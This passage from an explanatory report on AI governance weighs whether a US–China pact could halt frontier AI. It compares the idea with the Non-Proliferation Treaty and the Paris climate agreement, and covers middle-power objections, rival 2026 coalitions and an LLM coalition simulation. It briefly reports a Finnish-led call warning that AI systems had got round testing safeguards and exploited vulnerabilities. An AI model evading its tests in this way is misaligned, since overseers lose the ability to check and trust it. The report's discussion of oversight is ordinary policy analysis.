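|---|---|---|
| Disarmament by the nuclear powers | Mentioned only in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference to decide on extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | More conferences, every five years, if a majority wants them |
| Inspections | Left blank | By the International Atomic Energy Agency, with groups of states allowed to negotiate terms together |
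| Civil nuclear technology | A right to use it and exchange information | Also a duty on states able to help others to do so |

Mexico proposed the duty to negotiate on disarmament, and Italy was among the states that opposed an unlimited term. The superpowers kept what they cared about most, a ban on new nuclear-armed states. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July, only ten months after the identical drafts appeared.

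The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970, but several important states joined much later. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975, after settling how international inspectors would work alongside European ones, and Japan followed in 1976. France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep their bombs while forbidding everyone else to build any. It never joined, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Pakistan and South Africa also built their first bombs outside the treaty, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined.

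One episode from this period is close to what Scher and colleagues have in mind. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations. Both superpowers and several European governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the test but went on to build six bombs in secret.

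There is good historical evidence that two rivals can draft a treaty that nearly every state eventually accepts, but much less that they can do it fast enough or without exceptions. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, so by that standard the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done well, but a ban on superintelligence could fail because of a single holdout. The treaty also took two and a half years to get from identical American and Soviet drafts to entry into force, longer than the eight months to two years that the nearest outside developer might need to catch up with a paused frontier.

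An AI halt would be easier to defend than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the United States and China would have to stop too. But the United States would still have most of the world's AI compute, and a two-member council would decide when the halt ended, so India could make much the same complaint as it did in 1968.

### A climate deal that let each country choose

On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced climate targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Thirteen months later, nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement. The presidents had said that countries' responsibilities should differ "in light of different national circumstances", and negotiators also put that phrase into the Paris text.

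The announcement probably helped a great deal, because each of the two largest emitters had long used the other as a reason to wait. But joining the Paris Agreement required little of each country, since each chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. A limit on training runs can't work that way, because a single country that chose a high limit for itself would undo everyone else's restraint. The Paris Agreement has also survived two American withdrawals, both under Donald Trump, while a halt to frontier AI would end if the United States withdrew even once.

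### A deal made over their heads

Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, technology or influence, already worry about depending on those two countries for AI. Brookings fears that this dependence could leave them formally sovereign but with less and less practical control over their defence, industry and health systems. At present they can at least choose their supplier. A government that Washington cut off could turn to cheap Chinese models, and one that distrusted Beijing could buy American ones. They would lose that choice if the two powers agreed on what each country could have.

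They would also lose industries they are counting on. Brookings thinks middle powers' best opening is in AI for robots, factories and infrastructure. Japan's Noetra project, which it gives as an example, has investment from 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips to train models for robotics. Even if each of these chips were no faster than an H100, the cluster could reach the draft agreement's limit in about ten hours. Japan could build the cluster, but to use it for large training runs it would need an exception from the council, which would mean asking Washington and Beijing.

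Other states may also object to having no say in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said after the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

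Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that closed groups have trouble with verification, because inspectors need access wherever the risks are, and with legitimacy, because people are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan was criticising a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a coalition of democracies that would keep advanced chips from adversaries. The verification objection applies less to a US–China core, which would include most of the world's compute and China, the country Amodei's coalition leaves out. The legitimacy objection applies more, because two governments would be writing rules for about 190 others.

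The usual reply is that a wider negotiation may never finish. Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that there are hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles for AI but no comprehensive global framework, and that only a few states take part continuously in the most important efforts. Ryan's own example from biological weapons also supports this concern. Governments spent a decade negotiating how to verify the ban on them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed.

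That collapse is not clear evidence against wide negotiations, though, because a large group had produced a draft and one powerful country blocked it. This kind of failure would be much less likely if Washington and Beijing had already agreed on a text. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a compromise, in which the two rivals write the first draft and then let others amend it under a deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union took two years to agree with each other and ten months to agree with everyone else. The amendments were worth accepting because some of them gave reluctant states a reason to sign.

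The two powers might still be tempted to skip that stage, because most middle powers have little leverage over frontier developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules these jurisdictions have adopted or drafted for general-purpose AI. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union had a binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated. The paper describes middle powers as having to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

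Weak laws would also cause trouble for the two powers. A government that wanted to comply with a training limit would need the authority to inspect data centres and stop a training run, and many would have to pass new laws first. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have more leverage than this comparison implies, since it covers rules about AI models but not control of the chip supply.

### The rival groupings of 2026

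For now, the United States and China are competing to recruit other countries. In July 2026, Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. The following month, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The letter's drafters warned that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", according to the report, which the Taipei Times carried. A US official said countries could not "have it both ways". The immediate problem was Kazakhstan, a potential source of critical minerals, which had joined both groups.

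Nobody outside the US government knows whether the State Department sent the letter. Brookings points out that the letter doesn't mention China, so "duplicative initiatives" could include independent projects by middle powers. If Washington means to enforce its demands, it is using up goodwill it would need to bring the same countries into a joint agreement. But a deal with Beijing would free countries like Kazakhstan from having to choose sides, which might be one of its more attractive features.

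Middle powers have also been organising. On 21 September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They wanted mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body.

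The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, with signing still open to others. The next day's Dutch list, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI.

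The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way to shut down their models, including during training. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the meeting. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, and developers need to support outside testing only "where appropriate".

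Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, so the middle powers obtained promises from major American companies without Washington. Google and Meta did not sign, and the companies that did could easily abandon their voluntary promises if the US government objected.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a broader agreement than one between the United States and China. In September he warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A pause by only two countries could be partly verified, but it would be uneven. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements,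 according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

These governments want testing, incident reports and some form of oversight, all of which a US–China agreement might include. If Washington and Beijing proposed only those measures, most objections would probably be about who had written the text. If they proposed a halt to advanced AI development, other governments would probably object to the halt itself. The Paris signatories called advanced AI an unprecedented source of economic, scientific and social progress and wanted it to be widely available, and they did not call for a halt in anything they signed.

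Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Scher and colleagues similarly expect countries to join when they understand the risks better. A frightening enough accident might persuade more countries to join than chips or sanctions could, but by then there might be little time to negotiate.

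### Seventy-seven coalitions in a simulation

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to explore which governments and companies might work together. It examined the case of the American restrictions of October 2022 on exports of advanced chips to China. Two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, played 13 actors, including the American and Chinese governments, chipmakers and AI laboratories in both countries, TSMC, Taiwan, India and the European Union. The researchers gave each actor goals, limits on what it would accept, and a history based on public records.

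Each actor first chose what it would do alone. It then proposed joint projects to named partners, who could accept, reject or make a counter-offer. After six rounds the actors had formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. They had built two rival blocs instead. The Western bloc planned a chip factory in Arizona that would exclude China, and the Chinese bloc planned a $50 billion national chip fund. Most of the countries in between joined the Western bloc.

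The researchers then required every actor to include a rival in its proposals. This time 37 of 72 coalitions included members from both sides. The actors agreed on terms such as a jointly verified class of less powerful chips and an exchange of compute for safety measures, but they did not bargain over the most advanced chips.

The 77 supports only limited conclusions. Le and colleagues call the contrast between the two runs "a property of the instruction", because the models crossed the divide when told to and otherwise stayed on their own side. The choice of case also pushed them towards separate blocs. One government imposed the 2022 controls on the other, so an American actor seeking partners would naturally look among its allies. The simulation also included no shared danger like the one that is supposed to motivate an AI agreement.

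The models' training data also probably included the actual outcome. Both were trained on text written up to about 2024, when the world had already split over chips in much the way they described, so their answers could have come from news reports. The histories they were given also came from public documents, which Le and colleagues acknowledge capture lobbying and official statements better than private negotiations. Such records would miss exchanges like Sullivan and Wang's private channel, which helped prepare the Lima statement.

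The real American and Chinese governments have since cooperated at least modestly, through the Lima statement and the 2026 dialogue. The simulation included India, Taiwan and the European Union, but it didn't test how they would respond to a joint offer from Washington and Beijing, because the two never made one in it.
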